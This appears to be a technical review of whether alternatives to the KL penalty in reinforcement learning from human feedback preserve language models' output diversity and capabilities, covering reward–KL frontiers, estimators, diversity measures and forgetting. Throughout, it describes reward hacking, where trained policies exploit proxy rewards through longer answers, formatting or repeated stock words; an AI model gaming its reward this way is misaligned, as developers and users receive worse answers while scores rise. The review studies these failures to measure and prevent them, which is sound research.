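# Whether alternatives to the KL penalty preserve a language model's output diversity and capabilities better than anchoring to a reference model

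## The KL penalty, its alternatives and the question between them

Developers usually train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers, and then apply reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes its own answers, which are scored, and developers adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is almost always an imperfect measure of what the developers want, and long training can raise it while the answers get worse. The usual precaution is a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from an earlier version of itself. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Because preventing drift would also limit what the model can learn, researchers have proposed other safeguards that would let it change more without harm. Most of the evidence for these alternatives concerns the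 quality of the answers. Fewer studies have measured whether the answers stay varied or whether the model keeps the abilities it had before.

### Training on a reward

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy, and training changes it. The policy starts as a copy of an earlier model, usually one produced by supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). Developers keep a frozen copy of that earlier model as the reference model.

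In each training round, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, sample 16 responses to each of 32 prompts from the current policy. A scoring model grades all 512 responses. The algorithm compares each grade with the average for the same prompt, then changes the policy's weights to make above-average responses more probable and below-average ones less probable. This change is called a policy update, and a run consists of 200 of them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm, works similarly and also limits how far a single update can move the policy.

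The grades can come from a program that checks the answer, from another language model acting as judge, or from a reward model, which is a network fitted to human comparisons. Annotators pick the better of two responses, and the reward model learns scores such that the probability of preferring A to B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function. If A scores one point higher than B, it should win about 73% of the time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) calls all three proxy rewards, since each approximates a true reward that the developers cannot compute. Annotators usually compare responses from the starting model, so a reward model's scores are reliable only for text of roughly that kind.

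### The KL-penalised objective

With the penalty, training maximises

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

where x is a prompt, y a response that the policy π produces, r the proxy reward and π_ref the reference model. The first term is the average proxy reward. The KL term is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference model finds unlikely. The coefficient β sets the price of each unit of drift, so a larger β is a stronger anchor.

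If the policy produces a response with probability 2% and the reference model with probability 0.1%, the log ratio is log 20, or about 3 nats (the unit of KL under natural logarithms). *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sets β to 0.04. At that setting, an average drift of 3 nats incurs a penalty of 0.12 points of reward, so the drift increases the objective whenever it raises the average proxy reward by more than 0.12.

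This is the reverse KL, because it averages over the policy's responses. The forward KL averages over the reference model's responses instead. The direction matters for diversity because when the policy stops producing some acceptable kind of response, that kind drops out of the reverse-KL average and adds no penalty of its own.

According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on post-training, the first work to apply the method to language models chose a target KL and used a controller to raise β whenever the policy exceeded that target. Developers later settled on a small constant β, and many recent recipes for reasoning models have no KL term.

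The argument for the KL penalty is that it keeps the policy close to the reference model, where the proxy reward is accurate. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a last-resort hedge because it doesn't make the proxy more accurate. It limits the damage a bad proxy can do by limiting every kind of change to the policy. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty also keeps training from collapsing onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses.

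### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means that the proxy reward goes up while true quality stalls or falls. Many papers call the same thing overoptimisation.

Length is the best-documented case. Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three sets of preference data. On WebGPT, a question-answering set, the average answer grew from 100 tokens (word pieces) to 230. When they grouped answers by length, increases within the groups accounted for only 2% of the total gain in reward; the rest came from the shift to longer answers. In a further run, they replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a longer target length. That policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained with the real reward model. Language models judged these comparisons in place of human annotators and may themselves favour length, and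 longer answers are sometimes better, so the evidence is weaker than the 2% suggests. It still shows that a reward model can teach a policy very little besides length.

The KL penalty was on during the main runs and did not prevent this. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty coefficient β to 0.12, answers shrank to 120 tokens, but the new policy won only 45% of comparisons with the ordinary one. Removing the penalty from the length-only run also lowered the win rate over the starting model, from 64% to 51% on the dialogue dataset RLCD. They guess that the penalty rules out repetitive padding, to which the reference model assigns very low probability, so the policy lengthens its answers with fuller description instead.

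Formatting offers a similar shortcut. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favour lists, links, bold text and emojis. It also found that a reward model can become markedly biased towards such formatting even when biased examples make up less than 1% of its training data.

The problem persists in newer and larger models. Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series to counsel patients and, in a separate run, to write stories. The reward score rose throughout both runs, but the model's score on an outside counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37, and its score on a creative writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies opened with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had asked for. Quality and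 variety are distinct, although they fell together in these runs.

### How quality rises and falls with drift

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established the standard picture of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, whose judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage of training. Its score, called the gold reward, stood in for true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they trained a policy against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores as the policy's KL distance from the starting model grew.

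The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward climbed, peaked and came down. For reinforcement learning the gold curve fitted the formula

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), with d = √KL

in which a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The formula also implies that the whole gain has vanished once d is e times as large, which is about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, and so a later and higher peak. More comparisons helped too, though with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were hardly better than chance. The size of the policy made little difference to where the peak fell.

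Random noise in the proxy cannot easily explain why the gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions about the noise, it would only make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where features that the model scores highly, such as length, no longer indicate quality. The risk of producing such responses is also the best reason to stay near the reference model.

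The curves above all come from runs without a KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient β and found that every run followed the same curve of gold reward against KL. A stronger penalty only made the policy stop earlier on that curve, an effect they liken to early stopping. At a given KL, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward but no measurably higher gold reward, so the gap between the two was wider. The penalty therefore affected where a run ended on the reward–KL frontier, the best reward that a method reaches at each KL distance, but did not move the frontier itself. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings, and they tested only one policy size and one reward model size. They did not measure output diversity or retained capabilities, so the experiment does not show whether the penalty helps preserve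 either.

Later work has mostly extended the curve rather than revised it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much drift a given amount of data can support. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL budget. Drift beyond about log M therefore brings no further gain, and ten times as much data raises that limit by only about 2.3 nats. Their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, closely fit the predicted dependence on M, but they selected or reweighted samples from a fixed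 model and did not train a policy.

How much drift is safe thus depends on the reward, but a fixed anchor does not adjust for that and can even be counterproductive. In one test in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of training with automatically checked answers, learning across prompts was already making hacks rarer. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 cancelled that benefit and left accuracy at 0.821 instead of 0.978, because the penalty held the policy to the reference model's mix of sound and unsound answers.

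### The alternatives

A non-KL safeguard is a measure against reward hacking that does not rely on penalizing distance from a fixed reference model. Most research has focused on four families of these safeguards.

- Reward-model ensembles train several reward models and give the policy a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest, so that an error in one of them no longer pays.
- Weight averaging merges several fine-tuned copies of a reward model, or of the policy, into one by averaging their parameters.
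- Reward shaping transforms the proxy reward before the policy update, for instance by capping high scores or subtracting points for length.
- Gradient regularisation charges for the size of the training gradient, which steers the policy away from sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacks tend to lie.

These families differ in how they treat the KL term. Ackermann and colleagues train with gradient regularisation and β set to zero, so their results bear directly on replacing the anchor. They also study periodic resets, in which the current policy becomes the new reference model. A reset keeps the penalty but moves the anchor, so the policy can get far from the original model in stages. Ensembles, merged reward models and shaping all act on the reward and leave β for the experimenter to choose. *UMM-RM* (2025), for example, proposes a merged reward model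 and keeps the ordinary penalty in PPO. A good result from such a set-up is evidence for the combination, and may show that a weaker anchor is enough, but it cannot show that the anchor is unnecessary.

A KL term in a training recipe may limit the size of each update rather than anchor the model to a fixed reference. PPO restrains each update relative to a recent policy, which slows drift from the starting point but does not penalise the total distance from it. Baldo and colleagues include a KL regulariser taken from Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot AI model. Lambert describes Moonshot's recipes as having no reference policy, so that regulariser probably also limits only individual updates.

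### Quality, diversity and capability

A safeguard that lets the policy drift further should be judged on three criteria. The first is whether true quality, as measured by a gold reward, human judges or an outside benchmark, keeps rising at KL distances where it has begun to decline under ordinary training. The second is output diversity, both among repeated samples for one prompt and across responses to different prompts. The "galactic" stories lacked diversity across prompts, while "mode collapse" usually refers to the probability for a single prompt piling up on a few of the acceptable kinds of response. The third is whether the model retains the capabilities it had before training. OpenAI's InstructGPT team encountered this problem early and, as Lambert recounts, added ordinary text prediction to the objective to repair losses on public language benchmarks.

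Suppose a model writes birthday verses. Before training, it answers ten requests with ten different verses, five of them good, and it also translates well from Portuguese. A developer then trains it with a new safeguard and no anchor to a reference model, and it now answers all ten requests with the same excellent verse. Average quality and a plot of gold reward against KL would both show a large improvement, but neither would show that the model has lost its diversity. Its translations may be as good as before or may have got worse, and the developer won't know without testing them. A strong KL penalty might have preserved the variety and the translation skill but left half the verses bad.

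In the case of the five bad poems, the anchor kept the model from improving but did not make it worse. Capability loss means doing worse than the starting model at something, so detecting it requires a comparison with that model. The accuracy of 0.821 in *Wrong the Same Way* is lower than that of another trained policy, so by itself it is evidence of a missed gain. Ackermann and colleagues report win rates, gold scores and accuracy on mathematics problems. These measure quality on the trained task but not diversity, because a policy that gave every user the same good answer could score just as well.

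## How drift, diversity and capability are measured

Researchers usually evaluate safeguards against reward hacking by plotting reward against KL distance from the reference model. If the reward measures quality well, the plot can show whether quality keeps rising as the policy drifts. Output diversity and retained capabilities must be measured separately.

### Building a reward–KL frontier

Researchers draw a reward–KL frontier by training the same model several times, varying how strongly they restrain its drift. They plot each resulting policy's average reward against its KL distance from the reference model, and the upper edge of the points is the frontier. A method whose frontier lies above another's at every KL distance gets more reward for the same drift.

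In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) traced the frontier between reward and KL for a model that continues film reviews in a positive tone. They compared PPO with their own method, DPO, which pursues the same KL-penalised objective but learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They ran PPO with four target distances, from 3 to 12 nats, and DPO with four values of β, from 0.05 to 5. Including some simpler methods, the sweep had 22 runs. Every 100 training steps, they measured the average reward on test prompts and the KL summed over all the tokens of a response. They could measure the true reward exactly because it came from the sentiment classifier that had produced the preference data. For summarisation and dialogue they had no true reward, and reported win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of a frontier.

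DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same drift, even when PPO trained on the true reward, which was the classifier's own scores. A policy that trains on the true reward cannot hack it, so the gap must come from how efficiently each algorithm turned drift into reward. A better frontier between reward and drift therefore doesn't necessarily mean less reward hacking.

A method that takes less compute is to follow one run and plot its reward against KL as training proceeds. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) does this, and its curve for ordinary training bends back because KL overshot and then fell as the run converged. A plot of final policies would not show this overshoot. The same KL can therefore correspond to two rewards during a run, and a rule that stops training at a target KL may stop it too early.

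### Faults of the frontier

On a plot of proxy reward, a successful reward hack looks like progress. In the penalty experiment by Gao and colleagues, plotting only the proxy reward would have shown an improvement that did not appear in the gold reward. Testing on new prompts doesn't solve this if the same reward model scores the responses.

A language model can act as the judge instead. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) sweeps β for a 7-billion-parameter model and uses a 72-billion-parameter model as the annotator. But judges have biases too. Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with people's on pairs of summaries from DPO and PPO. People preferred DPO's summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary was better. Also asking which was more concise raised that to 54%, which changed the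 apparent winner from PPO to DPO.

Gao and colleagues concluded that KL distance is unsuitable for comparing how much different algorithms have optimised. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n has a KL distance of log n − (n − 1)/n, so it is only about 5.9 nats from the starting model even when n is 1,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward.

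KL measures how much probabilities change, but not the effects of the change. Suppose a policy always gives the same dangerous answer to 1% of prompts, and the reference model would have given that answer one time in a million. The KL on those prompts is 13.8 nats, but they add only 0.14 nats to the average over all prompts. A harmless new catchphrase in every response could easily add more.

Comparing methods by the reward they reach at a given KL puts non-KL safeguards at a disadvantage. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses the trade-off between gold reward and KL as its main metric because all its reinforcement learning methods pursue the same KL-constrained objective. That reason does not apply to the gradient regularisation of Ackermann and colleagues, which does not try to keep KL small. Such a method could earn less gold reward than its rivals at every small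 KL and still produce the best policy overall.

A KL distance also doesn't show which responses the policy has lost. Suppose a prompt has four good kinds of answer, and the reference model gives each 25% of the time. A policy that gives only two of them, equally often, has drifted by log 2, or 0.69 nats. A policy that still gives all four equally often, but opens every answer with a phrase the reference model used half the time, has drifted by the same amount.

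The KL divergence from the reference model has to be estimated, because computing it exactly would require a sum over every possible response. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce the noise in the estimate by averaging over all possible next tokens at each step instead of using only the sampled one. A policy can also increase its divergence just by writing longer answers. At 0.02 nats per token, a 100-token answer drifts by 2 nats and a 230-token answer by 4.6.

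Finally, a gap between two curves may be just noise. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with a new algorithm, KLQ, on summarisation and dialogue. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models with a range of penalty coefficients and plotted the final reward-model score against KL. The curves did not rise steadily even after smoothing, and the researchers attributed most of the differences to noise, which they lacked the resources to reduce with many repeated runs. Yet GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred KLQ's responses at every coefficient. There may therefore be a real difference in quality that the curves don't show, but the evidence for it is weak, because the judge saw only 32 prompts per task and even the 80% confidence intervals were wide.

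### What "the KL baseline" can mean

Two papers that both test an alternative against a KL penalty may have used quite different penalties. Developers must choose a formula for estimating KL from sampled tokens, and they must choose where in the algorithm to put the estimate. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common formulas in two positions. If ρ is the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's, the formulas are

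K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Suppose the policy gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, while the reference model gives them 25% and 75%. K1 is 0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second, while K3 is 0.19 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Both average 0.14, which is the true KL, but K3 varies less, and many developers prefer it for that reason.

The estimate can go into the reward, where the algorithm treats drift like a lower score, or into the loss, the quantity that training reduces by following its gradient. The two are not equivalent, because a change in the policy alters both the estimate for each response and how often each response occurs. Software that differentiates the loss automatically captures only the first effect. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that several open-source projects and papers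 missed the second effect. Some implementations also ignored how an early token affects drift later in the response.

With K1 in the loss, the remaining part of the gradient averages exactly zero, because the policy's probabilities must sum to one. The penalty therefore adds noise without anchoring the policy to the reference model, whatever the value of β. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt, popularised the use of K3 in the loss. The average gradient of this version is that of the forward KL at each token. A penalty that a paper describes as reverse KL may therefore act more like forward KL, although it still applies only to continuations of text that the policy itself has written.

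Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems with each combination, using only fresh responses from the current policy.

| Formula and position | Average effect on the policy | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct reverse-KL gradient | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | None | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | Biased gradient | Partial or complete collapse |
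| K3 in the loss | Forward-KL gradient at each token | Stable |

The two stable versions did not perform equally well. With the same data and β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. It scored 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not part of its training. A new safeguard could plausibly beat one of these baselines and lose to the other.

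The no-penalty baseline also varies with the training set-up. Shah and colleagues also tried asynchronous training, in which the policy learns from responses written by older versions of itself. Runs without a penalty became unstable, and adding either K1 to the reward or K3 to the loss stabilized them. The rewards came from checking answers against known solutions, so the benefit probably had little to do with preventing reward hacking. An alternative that loses to a KL penalty in such a set-up may just be worse at learning from old responses.

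### Measuring diversity

Measures of output diversity differ mainly in what they count as a different answer. The one that takes the least compute divides the number of distinct n-grams, or runs of n words, by the total number of n-grams. "Paris is the capital" and "The capital is Paris" contain six pairs of neighbouring words, five of them distinct, so they score 0.83 even though they mean the same thing. Longer texts also tend to repeat common phrases, so the score can fall just because training has made the answers longer.

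Embedding similarity comes closer to measuring meaning. A second network converts each response into a vector, and the average similarity between pairs of vectors indicates how alike the responses are. The result depends on that network, which may produce nearly identical vectors for two different proofs of one theorem. A language model can instead sort the responses into groups by meaning. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) points out that this requires extra computation for every response and makes the result depend on the model that does the sorting.

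Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. It equals −Σ p log p, which is zero when one outcome is certain and log m when m outcomes are equally likely. Researchers often calculate it for the next token and average over positions. This average measures how much the wording can vary, but it counts bad continuations along with good ones, so a model that spreads probability over many bad continuations can have higher entropy than one that spreads it over several good ones.

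All of these measures can compare responses within one prompt or across prompts, and the two results can differ.

Tasks with checkable answers allow more exact measures. If each sample is correct with probability P, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)^k

Averaged over many problems, pass@k can detect when a model solves a narrower range of problems, even if its accuracy is unchanged. A model that solves every problem half the time and a model that always solves the same half of the problems both have an accuracy of 50%, but pass@8 is 99.6% for the first and 50% for the second. Pass@k does not measure whether the correct answers to a problem differ from one another.

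Counting the different correct answers seems to fix this. If a share q_c of the correct answers uses solution c, the expected number of different solutions among k samples is

distinct@k = Σ_c [1 − (1 − P·q_c)^k]

P appears here too, so the count can go up simply because the model is right more often. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore propose pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), the chance that two correct answers to a problem are different solutions:

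PCMD = 1 − Σ_c q_c²

If correct answers split evenly between two solutions, PCMD is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. With a 95/5 split, it is 1 − (0.9025 + 0.0025) = 0.095. The following invented case shows how the three measures can give conflicting results for the same training run.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (P) | 20% | 90% |
| Split between two solutions | 50/50 | 95/5 |
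| pass@8 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| distinct@8 | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| PCMD | 0.50 | 0.095 |

The model has almost abandoned one of its two solutions, yet both pass@8 and distinct@8 have risen.

High accuracy isn't a sign of diversity in real models either. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 128 graph-colouring problems with several valid solutions each and sampled eight answers per problem. All 1,024 answers were correct, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 different colourings on average, and 95.1% of pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. This result provides little evidence about KL penalties, since outsiders don't know how OpenAI trained the model.

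PCMD only works where a program can tell one solution from another, which is possible for graph colouring but not for counselling or fiction. It also requires the model to give at least two correct answers to a problem. A trained policy may do so on more problems than the starting model, so the two averages can cover different sets of problems. PCMD also does not measure whether the extra solutions are worth having.

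Sampling temperature, which sets how readily the model picks less likely tokens, affects all of these measures. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that a higher temperature can yield more solutions but sometimes lowers accuracy. A diversity gain from a new safeguard matters little if the developers could have achieved it by changing the temperature.

### Testing for lost abilities

Researchers measure capability loss by testing a model before and after training, using benchmarks outside the training task. Rafailov and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons and PPO's in 26%. Because they reported no results from before training, we cannot tell whether either policy had got worse at summarising news.

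Even a before-and-after average can hide losses, because a model may forget some facts while learning others. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compare the answers question by question. They count a question as forgetting if the model answered it correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards, and as non-acquisition if the model got it wrong both times. In cases of non-acquisition, a strong anchor may have prevented the model from learning the answer. A weaker anchor might allow that learning, but it could make the forgetting worse.

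Suppose that a model answers 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly both before and after training, but 12 answers have gone from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. The average has not moved. Some of the 12 losses will be lucky guesses that failed the second time, and Harmon and colleagues estimate their share as

F_chance = (1 − a_before) / (m − 1) · (1 − a_after)

where a is accuracy and m the number of options per question. With four options, this gives 0.2/3 × 0.2, or about 1.3 questions, which leaves a forgetting score of 10.7%.

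Harmon and colleagues applied the method to released models and found that reasoning training that started from base models brought large gains in mathematics and logic. Forgetting was generally low, but it was high on questions about culture. They did not separate reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning, so we cannot attribute the pattern to the presence or absence of a KL penalty.

After training, a model may answer a question wrongly because it has lost some ability to follow instructions, even if it still knows the fact. Harmon and colleagues saw models specialised for programming answer a general question and then continue into code, which made the answer hard to extract. Including examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

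Measured capability also depends on when a model is tested. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested models repeatedly during training and found that, on average, they had solved up to 25% of a benchmark's questions at some point but got them wrong at the end. Part of this may be luck, since a model that solves a question half the time will probably succeed in at least one of many tests and may fail the last. Sampling several answers per question at each test would help distinguish luck from a real loss of ability.

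### What a fair comparison must report

A study that claims an advantage over KL anchoring on all three criteria should report at least the following:

- Quality on a measure that played no part in training, plotted against KL for several strengths of both the penalty and the alternative, with enough repeated runs to show the noise.
- The estimator behind the KL penalty, its position in the reward or the loss, the values of β, and the result of a run with no penalty.
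- The direction of the KL on the horizontal axis, and whether it is a total per response or an average per token.
- At least one diversity measure that does not rise with accuracy alone, for the starting model and every trained policy at the same sampling temperature. Open-ended tasks also need a comparison across prompts.
- Results for the starting model and every trained policy on tasks outside the training set, with the same prompts throughout and separate counts of the questions lost and gained.

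## Why a KL penalty can both keep and destroy diversity

Researchers disagree about what the KL penalty does to output diversity. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that it preserves the original model's diversity, while Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, blame it for the loss of diversity. Both groups start from the same formula for the policy that maximises the penalised objective. Either conclusion can follow from it, depending on how large β, the penalty's weight, is compared with the differences in reward.

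### The policy that maximises the objective

For a single prompt, the objective from the first section is the average of r(y) − β log π(y) + β log π_ref(y) over the policy's responses. Taking out the factor −β gives

J(π) = −β · E[ log π(y) − log( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The product inside the second logarithm would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives such a distribution:

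π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the optimal policy is π\*. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, in which the reference model is the prior, the reward provides the evidence and π\* is the posterior.

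Z cancels when we compare two responses. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build their analysis on the resulting formula for the log-odds:

log[ π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) ] = log[ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

For any two responses, the optimal policy's log-odds equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses. This table gives their rewards and reference probabilities, and its last three rows give the optimal policy at three strengths of the KL penalty.

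| | A | B | C | D | Average reward | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | | |
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| β = 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.10 | about 0 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| β = 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.002 | about 0 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 gets rid of the worthless response D, as intended. Lowering it further to 0.02 adds only 0.01 to the average reward, but C, which is nearly as good as the best responses, falls from one sample in ten to about one in 500.

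### Small gaps and exact ties

C disappears because the odds between two responses depend exponentially on the gap in their rewards. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a commonly used value, a gap of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equal responses more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

The KL penalty does little to stop the policy from narrowing because the penalty for narrowing is small. If m responses are equally likely under the reference model, a policy that gives only one of them has a KL divergence of log m from the reference, so its penalty is β log m. With 1,000 responses and β = 0.01, that is about 0.07 points of reward. If the top response scores more than 0.07 above the average, a policy that gives only that response achieves a higher penalized reward than one that keeps the reference model's full range.

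A weak anchor amplifies the reward model's errors in the same way. If C is as good as A but the reward model scores C 0.1 too low, a weak anchor still removes C, and the policy loses variety without any gain in quality.

Only the ratio of the reward gap to β matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Two papers that both report β = 0.05 may therefore have used anchors of very different strength. The standard form of GRPO also changes the gap, because it divides rewards by their spread within each group of samples. In a group with rewards of 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9, this turns a gap of 0.1 into a gap of 2.

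When two rewards are equal, the gap is zero and β has no effect on the ratio, so A and B stay at 4 to 3 in every row of the table. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this is the normal case in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where every correct answer usually earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. At the optimum, β then determines how often the policy is wrong but not the mix of correct answers. PCMD, the chance that two correct answers are different solutions, is therefore the same as in the reference model.

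A rare correct answer can still become much more common. Suppose the reference model gives one correct solution 8% of the time, another 2% of the time, and wrong answers the remaining 90%. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives the two solutions about 80% and 20% of the time. *SAGE* (2026) lists "low-density suppression" among the effects of the formula, meaning that responses with low probability under the reference model are at a disadvantage. When the two solutions earn equal rewards, this is true only in the sense that the rarer one never becomes as common as the other.

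Whether this counts as mode collapse depends on the definition. GX-Chen and colleagues count a policy as multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability, so a policy that keeps its starting model's odds of 99 to 1 between two correct solutions doesn't qualify. They propose adjusting the rewards so that such solutions end up equally likely. d'Aliberti and colleagues define solution-mode collapse as a fall in PCMD during training. By that definition, the same policy hasn't collapsed, because it is as diverse as its starting model.

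### Does strong anchoring cause collapse?

Diversity often falls in training with a KL penalty, and the formula for the optimum implies that this happens when the penalty is too weak, not too strong. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, training can change the log-odds between two responses by at most 1/β. At β = 10, no odds can change by more than about 11%, so the policy is almost a copy of the reference model and almost as diverse. But it also improves little. In the example, it would still give the worthless response D about 9% of the time.

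A policy anchored to a reference model with low diversity will also tend to have low diversity. If supervised fine-tuning has already taught the reference model to give one answer 99% of the time, a strongly anchored policy will do the same. Someone who tested only the trained policy might then blame the KL penalty for low diversity that the reference model already had.

A moderate anchor can sometimes produce more diversity than a strong one. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the reference model gives a response with a reward of 0.75 about 6.7 times as often as one with a reward of 1. Their formula predicts that the two become equally likely when the penalty weight β equals the reward gap divided by the gap in reference log-probabilities, or 0.25/1.9 ≈ 0.13. At β = 0.15, the more common response is still about 1.3 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.1, the higher-reward response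 is 1.8 times as likely, and at β = 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely. When they trained a small simulated policy over 100 possible outputs, the higher-reward response overtook the other between β = 0.15 and β = 0.1, as predicted.

Weakening the KL penalty can first spread probability to good responses that the reference model rarely gives, then, as the penalty weakens further, concentrate it on the highest-scoring responses. Diversity may therefore peak at an intermediate β, and a comparison of only two values could show it either rising or falling.

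### Does reverse KL have to pick one mode?

A related explanation for the loss of diversity is the direction of the divergence. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) states that the "mode-seeking" nature of reverse KL in theory forces the policy to converge on a single solution. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) likewise argues that methods that minimise reverse KL are susceptible to mode collapse.

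The intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. If we fit a single bell curve to a target with two humps, minimizing reverse KL places the curve on one hump, while minimizing forward KL stretches it over both humps and the empty space between them. GX-Chen and colleagues reproduced this, but when they fitted a distribution that could take any shape, both directions of KL recovered both humps. A language model is much closer to the flexible distribution than to the bell curve, although it uses the same weights for every prompt and so cannot fit each prompt's target independently.

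The penalty measures the policy's divergence from the reference model, but maximising the whole objective minimises the reverse KL between the policy and π\*. In the example, π\* at β = 0.02 gives both A and B large shares, so a policy that settled on one of them would not have reached the optimum. The conference version of the analysis, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), stresses that the regulariser affects both the shape of the target and the divergence being minimised. The diversity of the result therefore can't be predicted from the usual labels for the two KL directions alone.

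With a forward KL penalty, the optimum has a different form:

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. GX-Chen and colleagues derive this formula for the usual case in which the reference model can already produce some of the best responses. With β = 0.02, it gives A, B, C and D probabilities of about 0.55, 0.41, 0.035 and 0.002. The ratio of A to B is again 4 to 3, so forward KL doesn't even out equally good responses either. C gets 3.5% instead of 0.2%, which increases variety, but the worthless D is also more likely. The same β can represent different penalty strengths in the two objectives, so this comparison doesn't show that forward KL is better overall.

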